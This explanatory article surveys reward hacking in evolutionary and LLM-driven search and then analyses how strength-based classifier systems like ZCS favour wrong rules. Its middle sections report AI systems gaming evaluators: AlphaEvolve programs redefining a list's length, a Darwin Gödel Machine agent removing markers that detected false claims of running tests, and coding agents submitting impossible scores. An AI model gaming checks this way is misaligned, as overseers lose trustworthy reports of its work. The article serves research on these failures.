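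Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The test eliminated mutants that copied themselves faster everywhere, but mutants passed if they stopped copying themselves on those inputs, whatever they did elsewhere. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment, and replication rates still rose, though less. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, its descendants could benefit afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, during the run, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

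A test can also contain an unnoticed pattern that lets evolved solutions succeed without learning the task. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that should learn, within one lifetime, which objects are food and which are poison. The researchers changed the edible objects at random every generation so that evolution could not fix the answer in advance. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing whatever had happened last time. This stopped working once the researchers randomised the order. The score was reasonable, but measured fitness differed from true fitness because the test covered too few of the conditions that mattered.

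### Odd results that were not exploits

A solution that looks wrong is sometimes correct. Babak Hodjat tested a system on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must forward the correct one of several input signals. The system returned a solution that seemed to have too few rules to be correct. The team assumed the fitness calculation had a bug, but when they checked every possible case, the solution got them all right. It relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated the rules.

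Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was useful because the team wanted a wide range of gaits that a damaged robot could fall back on.

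Whether Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit missed its goal depends on what it was for. After 5,000 generations on a reconfigurable chip, it told two signal frequencies apart perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. This is fine if the circuit only has to work on that chip in that room, but the test was far too narrow for someone who wants a design to manufacture.

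Selection can also favour traits that the score does not measure, even when the score itself is sound. In early experiments, evolved programs filled up with junk code that had no effect on their behaviour. Random changes usually harm a program, but they are less likely to hit code that matters if most of the program is junk, so its offspring keep its score more often. The junk also made the programs slow to run and later improvements rarer. Likewise, when researchers let a population's mutation rate evolve, evolution turned mutation off, which helps in the short run but prevents adaptation in the long run.

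### How much the anecdotes can support

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. The journal *Artificial Life* published it in 2020. The accounts are first-hand, and many describe experiments that the researchers had already published. They show that exploitation happens in robotics, software repair, optics and games, and under quite different algorithms.

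These cases can't show how often evolved solutions exploit their objectives. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing strange occurred, and a dull exploit was less likely to get into the collection than a funny one. The collection also undercounts exploits, because scientific papers usually describe the final, successful experiment and omit exploits that the researchers fixed along the way. It also includes only exploits that somebody noticed. Krcah and Feldt became suspicious because the scores were too good to believe, but an exploit that raised a score by 5% might never attract attention.

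Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. Their view carries some weight because they are experienced practitioners, but it is an impression rather than a measured rate. They suggest a future survey of how often researchers are surprised.

### When a language model writes the mutations

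In older systems a mutation is a random edit, while in newer ones a large language model trained on text and code writes the edit. The system picks a parent program based on its score, gives the model the parent's code and a description of the problem, then runs the new program and records its score.

Users of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve supply a problem statement in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. A language model writes each new version of the program and, unlike random mutation, can use the problem statement to do so.

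*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as a frequent failure pattern in a study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One mathematician reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Programs also got high scores by returning a type of object that the evaluation function did not expect.

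Redefining length works because these programs are written in Python, where an object can define what its own length is. Suppose an evaluator checks each point in a list and then uses the list's length as the score. A candidate could return a special list that contains three valid points but gives its length as one million. Protecting the evaluator's code from changes does not prevent this, because the exploit leaves that code unchanged.

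Another user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating", and a third complained about the effort of closing the loopholes. These reports come from interviews and chat logs, and Bäuerle and colleagues do not count how many of the 2,300 experiments contained a hack. Most of these researchers work for the company that makes AlphaEvolve, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem. The mathematicians also had an automatic check for known types of hack before each experiment started, so some of the hacks they describe are ones that got past it.

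In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evolving program is a coding agent that edits its own code. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed a machine that rewrites itself whenever it can prove mathematically that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the real system uses performance on programming tasks as a proxy for improvement. It tests each new version and keeps the results in an archive.

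The proxy seems to have worked on its main task. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% after 80 rounds. The best agent from that run also solved 28.9% of the tasks on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, which suggests that the improvement did not come only from tricks specific to SWE-bench.

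A separate run on Polyglot shows a milder problem. On the 50 tasks used in the search, the original agent scored 14.0% and the selected agent 38.0%. On the full benchmark, they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The original agent's score hardly changed, while the selected agent's fell by about seven points. The selected agent's higher score on the small set could be partly luck, which would explain the drop without a hack.

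The hacking occurred in a side experiment on coding agents' false claims of tool use, such as saying they had run tests when they had not. The developers set the system to reduce these claims and scored it with functions that checked for them. The Decoder reports that the system developed some real countermeasures but in some cases removed the markers used to detect the false claims. *Darwin Godel Machine* describes an agent that scored high without solving the problem, and notes that such hacking was more frequent when the developers did not hide the checking functions.

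Such hacks are harmful in a system that improves itself. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) observes that self-improving systems tend to improve for a while and then level off, at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well its improvement is measured.

### Reading the evaluator

GenProg deleted the target files because one of many random edits happened to do so. Redefining the length of a list takes several lines of code that raise the score only when all of them are in place, so selection could not assemble them one by one. Random edits would almost never produce them all at once, but a language model can write them in a single mutation.

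A model that writes mutations and can see the evaluator's code can also look for inputs that the code handles wrongly, whereas random mutation finds them only by chance. This does not depend on the model having a high score as its goal. The difference between hidden and visible checking functions in the Darwin Gödel Machine is consistent with this, but one comparison in a side experiment is weak evidence. The argument that a mutating program has no representation of the target holds for a list of twenty numbers, but not for a model that writes the mutations.

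*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports how often this happens on one problem. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. The paper's system, Vesper, gives the parent program and the evaluation code to a coding agent that can read files, run tests and revise its work before submitting a candidate. In some runs, a second agent inspected every candidate and excluded those that exploited the evaluator. In some, the agents could also search a history of earlier attempts. For each setting, the table gives the best score from two runs and averages the other figures over both.

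| Model | Hack check | History | Candidates | Flagged as hacks | Highest raw score | Highest valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.631 | 2.631 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | no | 338 | 7.8% | 2.636 | 2.636 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | yes | 742 | not checked | over 10 billion | 2.636 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | no | 452 | not checked | over 10 billion | 2.636 |
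| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.612 | 2.612 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | no | 101 | 0% | 2.627 | 2.627 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | yes | 90 | not checked | 2.636 | 2.636 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | no | 110 | not checked | 2.636 | 2.636 |

Simple geometry rules out scores far below ten billion. The circles' total area, π times the sum of the squared radii, cannot exceed 1. For a given sum of squares, the sum of 26 radii is largest when they are all equal, so it cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. For the unchecked runs, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best valid one. That filter would miss a false score of 2.7.

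Vesper barred flagged candidates from becoming parents, so most of the hacks counted in the flagged percentages were new, written by an agent that had started from a program without one. Even a 7.8% chance of a hack in each new candidate, if independent of the others, gives a 98% chance of at least one among the first 50.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more. They compared only two models on one task, with two runs per setting, and the agent that flagged the hacks ran on gpt-5.1-codex-mini, which might overlook its own tricks. The unchecked runs offer some independent support, since the larger model produced impossible scores there and the smaller one produced none. Even so, two models cannot establish a trend, and a different evaluation function could give very different percentages. These figures are unstable, as the gap between 16.6% and 7.8% for the same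 model shows.

### One inflated score and the choice of parents

A hack does more damage in an evolutionary loop than in a single attempt because the next candidates are built on it. If a hacked program scored ten billion and four legitimate programs scored about 2.6 each, fitness-proportional selection would choose a legitimate one only about once in a billion draws.

Vesper chooses parents by rank, which limits the initial effect of a false score. It keeps five populations of at most five programs each. With probability 0.7 it takes a parent from the top fifth of a population, which is a single program when the population is full, and otherwise it takes one of the rest. The size of the false score therefore doesn't affect how often the program is chosen. But no legitimate program can displace it from the top, because the highest legitimate score is below 2.88. Its descendants inherit the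 trick and fill the remaining places, and after every 50 candidates Vesper copies the top programs into neighbouring populations.

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that this takeover makes further search effectively meaningless, and they write that the larger model did better with the hack check than without it. Their results do not support this. The unchecked runs contained scores above ten billion and still reached a valid 2.636, which is as good as the best checked run and better than the other checked run. Perhaps the good solutions appeared before the first hack, or in a population it had not yet reached. The way parents are chosen gives good reason to expect a takeover, but this experiment does not show that it harmed the search on a problem where good solutions come early.

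### Compared with reinforcement learning

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution with reinforcement learning as ways to push a language model towards a high score. It used 72 simulated systems of rules, such as regulations for an industry. The model had to propose strategies that scored well under the rules, and nobody asked it to look for loopholes. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal weights, while the evolutionary method left the model unchanged and had it mutate and recombine a population of written strategies.

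Reinforcement learning and evolution both found many loopholes. One test used rules modelled on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had since closed. Reinforcement learning found 61% of the known loopholes and evolution found 53%. The researchers also planted loopholes in two sets of invented rules. The two methods did equally well on one set, and on the other evolution found 59% and reinforcement learning 52%. The evolved strategies tended to be vaguer and less feasible than those from reinforcement learning, and they stopped working sooner when the simulated authorities kept adding rules.

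Liu and colleagues rely on another language model to decide whether a strategy matches a known loophole, though it agreed with human judgement on 93 of the 100 pairs they checked. Their simplest baseline sampled the unchanged model as often as the other methods did, with no selection between rounds. It found 54% of the known loopholes in the real regulations and 61% in one of the invented sets, about as many as evolution did. On the other invented set, it found 44% and evolution found 52%. Selection over generations therefore added little to the number of loopholes found in two of the three sets.

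## Learning classifier systems: how wrong rules earn high fitness

GenProg and AlphaEvolve score each complete program. A learning classifier system evolves individual if-then rules, so it has to divide the reward for their joint behaviour among them. The traditional method can assign higher fitness to a rule that is wrong half the time than to one that is always right, even when the reward matches the goal exactly.

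### How a strength-based system works

John Holland proposed learning classifier systems in 1976. In 1994 Stewart Wilson published a minimal version, the zeroth-level classifier system (ZCS), which left out several common features to make the effects of the basic learning mechanism easier to see. Cliff and Ross (1995), in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, rebuilt ZCS from Wilson's description, reproduced his results and then tested it on harder tasks.

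Their ZCS contains 400 rules. Each rule has a condition, an action and a strength, which is a running estimate of the reward the system receives when it uses the rule. The condition has one character for each bit of the input. A 0 or a 1 matches only that value, while # matches either, so the condition 1#0 matches the inputs 100 and 110.

The # lets one rule cover many situations. In Wilson's test tasks, ZCS steers a simulated animal around a grid in search of food. The animal senses the eight cells around it, and two bits describe each cell as food, a tree or empty. The rule "if there is food to the north, go north" has to specify only the two bits for the northern cell and can have # everywhere else. It is right whatever the other seven cells contain, so it replaces 3⁷ = 2,187 rules without a #. But a # can also make a rule ignore a difference that matters.

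On every time step, ZCS finds the rules whose conditions match the input and adds up their strengths for each action. It then picks an action at random, with probability proportional to the action's total. If the matching rules for going north have a combined strength of 60 and those for going east have 20, the animal goes north three times in four.

The rules that recommended the chosen action then receive a payment R, which changes each rule's strength s:

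s ← s + β(R − s).

The learning rate β lies between 0 and 1, and Wilson set it to 0.2. If a rule starts with a strength of 20 and receives 1000 every time it acts, its strength rises to 216, then 373, then 498, and gradually approaches 1000. If the payments vary, the strength stays near their average, with recent payments counting most.

R includes any reward from the environment and a payment based on the strength of the rules that match on the next step, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.71. This scheme, a version of the bucket brigade, slowly passes credit back to moves the animal made long before it found food. ZCS divides each payment equally among the rules that acted together, so the formula gives a rule's average reward only when the rule acts alone. Matching rules that recommended a different action lose a tenth of their strength.

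On about one step in eight, a genetic algorithm picks two parent rules from the whole population with probability proportional to strength. It copies them, sometimes swapping parts between the copies and occasionally changing a character. The offspring take half of their parents' strength and replace two rules in the population. ZCS is more likely to delete weaker rules. Strength therefore affects both what the system does now and which rules it will contain later.

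ZCS creates a new rule, a step called covering, when no rule matches the input or when the matching rules together have less than half the average strength of a single rule. It builds the rule from the current input, turns about a third of the characters into #, and chooses the action at random. The new rule starts with the population's average strength.

### A rule that is wrong half the time

Kovacs (2000), in *Strength or Accuracy?*, analyses how this kind of fitness can favour wrong rules. A made-up task with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1, shows how this happens. In state 0, the correct action is 0, which earns a reward of 1000. In state 1, the correct action is 1, which earns 200. Wrong actions earn nothing, and all rewards are immediate.

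Only six rules are possible. The table gives the average payment for each, assuming the system uses a rule equally often in every state it matches and the rule does not share its payments.

| Rule | Payment in state 0 | Payment in state 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 then 0 | 1000 | does not match | 1000 |
| 0 then 1 | 0 | does not match | 0 |
| 1 then 0 | does not match | 0 | 0 |
| 1 then 1 | does not match | 200 | 200 |
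| # then 0 | 1000 | 0 | 500 |
| # then 1 | 0 | 200 | 100 |

A rule is overgeneral if it applies in several situations and is wrong in some of them. Both rules with a # are overgeneral, but "# then 1" does little harm because it is weaker than the correct rule in either state. "# then 0" is a strong overgeneral, meaning it is stronger than a correct rule it competes with. In state 1, it has a strength of 500 and competes with "1 then 1", which is never wrong but has a strength of 200.

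If the population contains one copy of each rule, the rules for action 0 have a total strength of 500 in state 1, and those for action 1 have 300. The system therefore takes the wrong action, 0, five times in eight in that state. If it always took the action with the higher total, as some classifier systems do, it would be wrong every time.

The genetic algorithm makes this worse. "# then 0" is two and a half times as likely as "1 then 1" to become a parent, and "1 then 1" is two and a half times as likely as "# then 0" to be the next rule deleted. Failures in state 1 only weakly counteract this. When "# then 0" acts there and receives nothing, its strength falls from 500 to 400, but its next correct use in state 0 raises it to 520. Its strength would fall below 200 only after five failures in a row.

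The reward does not cause any of this, because it ranks the actions correctly in every state. The correct action earns a reward of 1000 in state 0 and 200 in state 1, and the wrong action earns nothing in either. A system that maximizes the reward will therefore behave exactly as the designer wants.

We can check this by scoring complete sets of rules instead of single rules. A set containing "0 then 0" and "1 then 1" averages 600 per step, while a set containing only "# then 0" averages 500. Pittsburgh-style classifier systems breed complete rule sets, and under the same reward they would select the correct one.

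A rule's average reward fails as a proxy for how much the rule contributes to the system, because it also depends on how much reward is available in the states the rule matches. "1 then 1" averages 200 because state 1 offers nothing better. Ranking the two rules by how far they fall short of the best available reward would put them in the right order, since "1 then 1" loses nothing and "# then 0" loses 100 on average. But a classifier system does not know the best available reward in advance.

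In *ZCS Redux*, Bull and Hurst calculated how selection changes a whole population in a similar task. The best action earned a reward of 3000 in one state and 1000 in the other, and the strong overgeneral rule averaged 1504. They started with 400 rules, divided equally among the six types, and used each rule's average reward as its fitness. Their simplest model had no mutation, crossover or sharing of rewards between rules.

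The population ended up with only one type of rule, the correct one for the state with the higher reward, and had no rule for the state with the lower reward. The overgeneral rule, with an average of 1504, had an advantage over the correct rule for the lower-reward state, but a rule that averages 3000 has an advantage over both. Breeding by strength can therefore drive out a correct rule even without any overgeneral rules, because another correct rule receives a higher reward in a different state.

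### When the wrong rule wins

The two-state case gives a general condition. Let c be the payment where the overgeneral rule is correct, i the payment where it is incorrect, and a the payment for the correct action in that second state. If the system uses the rule equally often in both states, the rule is a strong overgeneral when

(c + i)/2 > a.

In the task above, the condition is (1000 + 0)/2 > 200. If wrong actions earn no reward, it becomes c > 2a, so one state's reward must be more than twice the other's. Rewards of 1000 and 600 would not meet this condition, because the overgeneral rule would average 500 and the correct rule 600.

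If every correct action earns the same reward, then c = a and the condition becomes (a + i)/2 > a, which is true only if i > a. But then the supposedly wrong action would earn more than the correct one, so equal rewards for correct actions rule out strong overgenerals in this task. Kovacs calls a reward function biased if it gives different rewards for correct actions in different states, and he shows that strong overgenerals depend on such a bias. In *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, Kovacs (2001) calls these rules the Achilles' heel of traditional classifier systems and sets out the minimal conditions for them.

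The factor of two depends on how often the system uses the rule in each state. If a fraction p of its uses occur in the state where it is correct, the condition is

pc + (1 − p)i > a.

With rewards of 1000 and 200, the rule "# then 0" stays stronger than "1 then 1" as long as more than 20% of its uses occur in state 0. With rewards of 1000 and 600, which looked safe, it becomes a strong overgeneral once that share exceeds 60%.

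Because ZCS rewards only the rules that acted, the rule that recommends the mistake gets stronger as the system learns to avoid that mistake. Suppose the system begins to learn and takes action 0 in state 1 only a quarter as often as in state 0. Four-fifths of the rule's uses are now in state 0, and its average reward rises from 500 to 800. The tax on matching rules that did not act works against this, but it also weakens "1 then 1" whenever the system takes the wrong action. Equal rewards avoid the problem at any p, since a mixture of a and something smaller can never exceed a.

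Adding 1000 to every payment does not help, because it raises both sides of the condition by 1000. Doubling every payment does not help either, because it doubles both sides. A penalty for the wrong action in state 1 does help, but if "# then 0" is used equally often in both states, the penalty must exceed 600 to bring the rule's average below 200. Penalties can also make strengths negative, which ZCS cannot handle because it selects rules with probability proportional to strength.

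These calculations leave out a good deal. In ZCS, for example, rules that act together divide the payment, so "# then 0" would receive less than 1000 in state 0 whenever "0 then 0" was also present. Kovacs acknowledges in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* (2004) that he simplified the classifier system so drastically that the analysis had to be qualitative. Such calculations explain how a wrong rule can come to dominate, but the exact thresholds will differ in a real system.

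### Reasons for unequal pay

A designer who has labelled examples of the correct action in every state can easily make the rewards equal by giving 1000 for each correct action and nothing for any other. Kovacs nevertheless considers why someone might bias the reward in a one-step task, and there are some fairly ordinary reasons to do so.

One reason to make rewards unequal is that some mistakes matter more than others. Suppose a system inspects cars. In state 0 a brake disc is cracked and the car should go to a mechanic, while in state 1 a door is scratched and the car should go to the paint shop. To reflect the difference in importance, the correct decision earns 1000 in state 0 and 200 in state 1, and a wrong decision earns nothing. If the system had room for only one rule, "always send the car to the mechanic" would be the right choice. With both states equally common, it would earn 500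 on average, against 100 for "always send the car to the paint shop". Under equal rewards the two rules would tie. A system with enough rules for both states loses nothing under equal rewards, because its best behaviour is the same either way.

A designer may also want the system to search more in some states than in others. Breeding by strength produces more rules for high-reward states, and so more variations to try there. This is useful if those states are the difficult or important ones. But the same process left the low-reward state without rules in Bull and Hurst's simple model, so a designer who relies on it has to keep the difference in reward moderate.

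In other tasks the designer doesn't choose the rewards. Bull and Hurst list uses of ZCS to represent traders in a simplified market and agents in a simulated electricity market. If the reward is profit, a good decision will earn less in a quiet market than in a busy one. To reward both equally, the designer would need to know the best possible profit in each situation, which would mean already knowing the decisions the system is meant to find.

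### Delayed rewards are biased already

Equal rewards are also not enough to prevent strong overgenerals when the reward comes at the end of a sequence of actions. A rule that passes credit backwards through the sequence estimates the value of each action, which is the reward that will follow if the system acts correctly from then on, discounted for each step of delay. Value therefore replaces immediate reward in the condition for a strong overgeneral. Kovacs's 2000 paper shows that non-trivial tasks with several steps have biased value functions, and his 2004 paper describes the bias as high.

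For example, suppose an animal is in a corridor with food at one end. Reaching the food always gives a reward of 100, and the discount factor is 0.9. The correct move is worth 100 one step from the food, 90 two steps away and 81 three steps away. Walking into a tree two steps from the food wastes one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81.

A rule that is right one step from the food and wrong two steps away averages (100 + 81)/2 = 90.5, slightly more than the 90 that the correct rule for two steps gets. The difference grows quickly with distance. Six steps from the food, the correct move is worth 59.05 and a move that wastes one step is worth 53.14. A rule that is right next to the food and wrong six steps away averages 76.6, well above the correct rule's 59.05.

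This holds for any discount between 0 and 1. Call the discount γ, and let V be the value of the correct move in the state where the rule is right. In a state k steps farther from the food, the correct move is worth γ^k V, and a wrong move that wastes one step is worth γ^(k+1) V. The wrong rule has the higher average if

(1 + γ^(k+1))/2 > γ^k,

which we can rearrange as

1 − γ^k (2 − γ) > 0.

Since k is at least 1, γ^k is at most γ, so the left-hand side is at least 1 − γ(2 − γ) = (1 − γ)². This is positive whenever γ is less than 1, so the wrong rule always wins.

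If an error wastes m steps, the condition becomes 1 + γ^(k+m) > 2γ^k. When m is no larger than k, the left side exceeds the right by at least (1 − γ^k)², so the wrong rule still wins. In a corridor, a move in the wrong direction usually wastes two steps, one away from the food and one back, so a rule that makes this error is a strong overgeneral if its two states are at least two steps apart.

The result can fail if an error loses much more reward than the distance between the states does. With a discount of 0.9, a rule that is right one step from the food and wastes two steps at the next cell averages 86.45, less than the 90 that the correct rule earns at that cell. At six steps from the food, the error must waste at least twelve steps for the correct rule to earn more. At eight steps or more, the correct rule always earns less, because its move is worth less than 50, and a rule that earns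 100 next to the food averages at least 50 even if its wrong move never leads to food.

The designer of this corridor already gives equal rewards, since the food is worth 100 on every trial. The differences in payoff come from the discount, which the system needs to prefer short routes. Without it, walking into a tree before going to the food would earn as much as going straight there.

### Sudden failures in a corridor

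Cliff and Ross had come across this problem several years before Kovacs's analysis, while testing ZCS with one or two bits of memory, added so that it could distinguish places that looked the same to the animal. ZCS learned to use the memory in two small mazes, but its performance occasionally collapsed without warning, almost to the level of an untrained system.

Cliff and Ross first suspected the memory. They also considered what they call deceptively lucky exploration. ZCS sometimes tries a weak action, and if several places look the same, an action that is wrong in most of them may happen to be rewarded several times in a row. Its strength then rises at the expense of the better action.

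To exclude luck of this kind, Cliff and Ross designed Woods14, a winding corridor one cell wide with trees on both sides and food at one end. Its 18 cells all look different to the animal, and in each only one of the eight possible moves leads closer to the food. They expected this to be fairly trivial for ZCS and meant to use ZCS without memory as a control, but to their surprise it could not learn the corridor reliably.

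They then tried shorter corridors of 6 to 14 cells, with Wilson's settings unchanged. Each run had 10,000 trials. A trial started in a random cell and ended when the animal reached the food. They tracked the average number of steps to the food over the last 50 trials and averaged the results of ten runs. The table shows how performance changed with corridor length.

| Cells | Average steps if every move is correct | Performance of ZCS |
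|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | similar to its good results in Wilson's first grids |
| 9 | 5 | some temporary lapses |
| 10 | 5.5 | a lapse almost to the untrained level |
| 13 | 7 | lapses merge into long poor periods |
| 14 | 7.5 | only very rarely close to the best possible |

Single runs often found nearly perfect rules, even in the longer corridors, and then lost them, which the averages don't show. In corridors of 12 or more cells, performance in the worst periods was worse than a random walk. In one run with 13 cells, such a period began around trial 8,520 and lasted about 500 trials. Adding memory made the results in these corridors significantly worse.

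Cliff and Ross traced some of the collapses step by step and concluded that two processes were interacting, one of which they call greedy classifier creation. An animal that moves correctly passes through the cell next to the food on every trial, but it visits the far end of a 14-cell corridor only when it starts there, on one trial in 14. Rules for the cells near the food therefore gain strength sooner.

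Rules for cells near the food gain more fitness. With a discount of 0.71, the correct move in the farthest cell is worth only about 1.2% (0.71¹³) as much as the correct move next to the food. Parents come from the whole population, so rules for the near cells produce most of the offspring, which replace weak rules, mostly those for the far cells. When Cliff and Ross counted the rules that matched each cell, they found a disproportionate number near the food and few at the far end.

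Eventually ZCS may delete the only rule for a distant cell. On the next visit, covering creates a rule with a random action, which has a one in eight chance of being correct. If it is wrong, the animal has to repeat the move until the rule's strength drops enough to trigger covering again. With Wilson's settings, this takes roughly ten attempts if the animal is walking into a tree. On average, covering creates seven wrong rules before a correct one, so one missing rule can easily waste 70 steps in a corridor where the longest route takes 14.

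But this explains only one bad trial. The animal can reach the food only by making the correct move in every cell on the way, so ZCS must have created the missing rule by the end of the trial, and the next trial should go well. Further deletions might set off a chain reaction, but Cliff and Ross thought a different process did much more to keep performance low for hundreds of trials.

This process is the spread of what they call conflicting over-general classifiers, rules that match several inputs requiring different actions. Most cells in the corridor look alike, with six trees and two empty cells around the animal. The inputs from the second and seventh cells from the food differ in only four of the 16 bits, so a rule with # in those four places matches both, but the correct move is south in the second cell and north in the seventh.

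Suppose such a rule recommends south, with a reward of 1000 and a discount of 0.71. Going south is worth 710 in the second cell. In the seventh, it takes the animal a step away from the food and is worth about 65, while the correct move, north, is worth 128. Counting the two cells equally, the overgeneral rule averages 387, three times the value of the correct rule for the seventh cell. The true average would be higher because the animal passes through the second cell more often.

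Cliff and Ross found that during the bad period of the 13-cell run, the rules for the cells beyond the seventh recommended wrong moves, either back along the corridor or into a tree. These rules were much stronger than rules that covering had just created, and they were general enough to also match cells near the food, as one would expect if they had earned their strength there. This also explains why the collapses last, since each correct use near the food restores the strength that a rule has lost farther away.

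Cliff and Ross also trained ZCS for 5,000 trials on a corridor of only four cells, then checked what its rules would do in the full corridor of 18. The rules recommended wrong moves in eight of the cells that ZCS had never visited. In the last cell, an overgeneral rule happened to recommend the right move. This confirms that rules formed near the food can apply in distant cells where they are wrong. But no correct rules existed for those cells, so the test could not show an overgeneral rule beating a correct one. Cliff and Ross also did not run the corridor without any # in the conditions, which would have helped to separate the effect of overgeneral rules from that of greedy creation.

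They also checked whether the failures occurred only on grids. In another simulation, the animal moved in small, slightly random steps across an open plane and had to find an invisible patch of reward by looking at a single round obstacle. Moving at random, it travelled about 790 units to reach the patch, while a direct route with perfect information would average about 20. ZCS did better than random on average, but it again found good sets of rules and then lost them abruptly. It had learned to bounce back and forth between neighbouring regions near the reward, and each crossing counted as another action, so even short journeys became long chains of actions.

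Cliff and Ross concluded that ZCS keeps overgeneral rules because it cannot penalise a rule for being inconsistent. They thought that Wilson's next system, XCS, which bases a rule's fitness on how accurately it predicts its reward, should do better on long chains. Bull and Hurst dispute this explanation. Their ZCS learned the full 18-cell corridor with 800 rules and a learning rate of 0.8. They blame the earlier failures on unsuitable settings that prevented payments from being divided properly among rules.

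## Two repairs to rule fitness: accuracy and shared reward

ZCS uses a rule's strength both to choose actions and to decide which rules reproduce. An estimate of reward is useful for the first job, but average reward can be a poor proxy for the second. In 1995 Wilson published XCS, which separates the two jobs and selects rules to reproduce by how accurately they predict their reward. Bull and Hurst keep strength for both jobs and argue that dividing each reward among the rules that earned it is enough, provided the settings suit the task.

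Crediting rules for accuracy is older than ZCS. As Bull and Hurst note, Holland and Judith Reitman's 1978 system, the first classifier system implemented, credited a rule only if the reward it predicted was no more than the reward received.

### How XCS scores a rule

An XCS rule has a condition and an action, like a ZCS rule, but it has three numbers in place of the ZCS rule's strength: a prediction p of the payoff it will receive, an estimate ε of how far that prediction is usually off, and a fitness F. In a one-step task, the payoff P is the reward. In a longer task, P is the reward plus the discounted value XCS currently predicts for the best action on the next step.

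All matching rules that recommend the chosen action form the action set. Each of them updates its error and its prediction, with a learning rate β:

ε ← ε + β(|P − p| − ε)

p ← p + β(P − p).

XCS then converts the error into an accuracy κ. If ε is below a threshold ε₀, κ is 1. Otherwise

κ = α(ε/ε₀)^(−ν),

where α and ν are constants. Finally, XCS divides each rule's accuracy by the total accuracy of the action set, which gives a relative accuracy κ′, and moves the rule's fitness towards it:

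F ← F + β(κ′ − F).

Wilson had adopted this version of the accuracy function by the middle of 1998. *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins* (Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown, 2011) describes two earlier ones. The first, which Wilson never published, gave every rule above the threshold the same low accuracy, so the genetic algorithm had little information for improving inaccurate rules. In the second, from the 1995 paper, accuracy fell exponentially as the error rose. Wilson replaced it because it barely distinguished two small errors, even if one was twice the other. This was a problem in tasks with many steps, where rewards far from the goal are heavily discounted and errors are therefore small. With the power function and ν = 5, a typical value, doubling an error above the threshold always cuts accuracy by a factor of 32.

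In the task where the correct action earns 1000 in state 0 and 200 in state 1, suppose that α = 0.1, ε₀ = 10 and ν = 5. Suppose also that XCS uses each rule equally often in every state it matches, and that the rules' predictions have settled.

| Rule | Prediction | Error | Accuracy κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 then 0 | 1000 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 then 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 then 1 | 200 | 0 | 1 |
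| # then 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.0000000003 |
| # then 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The rule "# then 0" had two and a half times the strength of "1 then 1" in the earlier calculation. Now "1 then 1" is perfectly accurate and "# then 0" has almost no accuracy, because it predicts 500 and receives either 1000 or nothing.

XCS picks parents from the current action set, so these two rules never compete directly to become parents. "# then 0" competes with "0 then 0" in state 0 and with "1 then 0" in state 1, and it loses both times. "1 then 0" always recommends the wrong action, but it correctly predicts a reward of 0.

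To behave well, XCS needs the rule "1 then 0". It chooses an action by averaging the predictions of the matching rules for each action, weighted by fitness, and picking the action with the highest average. In state 1 it predicts almost exactly 0 for action 0 and 200 for action 1, so it picks action 1. If "1 then 0" were missing, "# then 0" would be the only rule for action 0 in that state, and XCS would compare 500 with 200 and wrongly pick action 0. Mutation can create the missing rule by turning the # into a 1. Exploration also helps, because XCS normally chooses at random on about half of its trials and so keeps collecting evidence about actions that look bad.

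XCS favours general rules because of how it picks parents. A rule that matches twice as many inputs appears in about twice as many action sets, so it has about twice as many chances to reproduce. Among equally accurate rules, the most general therefore tends to spread. The accuracy formula itself does not favour general rules, and a population of fully specific rules would be perfectly accurate in this task.

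### Overgeneral by another definition

A ZCS rule is overgeneral if it recommends the wrong action in some of the situations it matches. XCS bases a rule's fitness on how predictable its payoff is, regardless of whether its action is right. Kovacs argues in his 2001 paper that the two approaches need different definitions because they have different goals. In an accuracy-based system such as XCS, a rule is overgeneral if the average payoff for its action differs enough between the situations it matches to push its error above the threshold.

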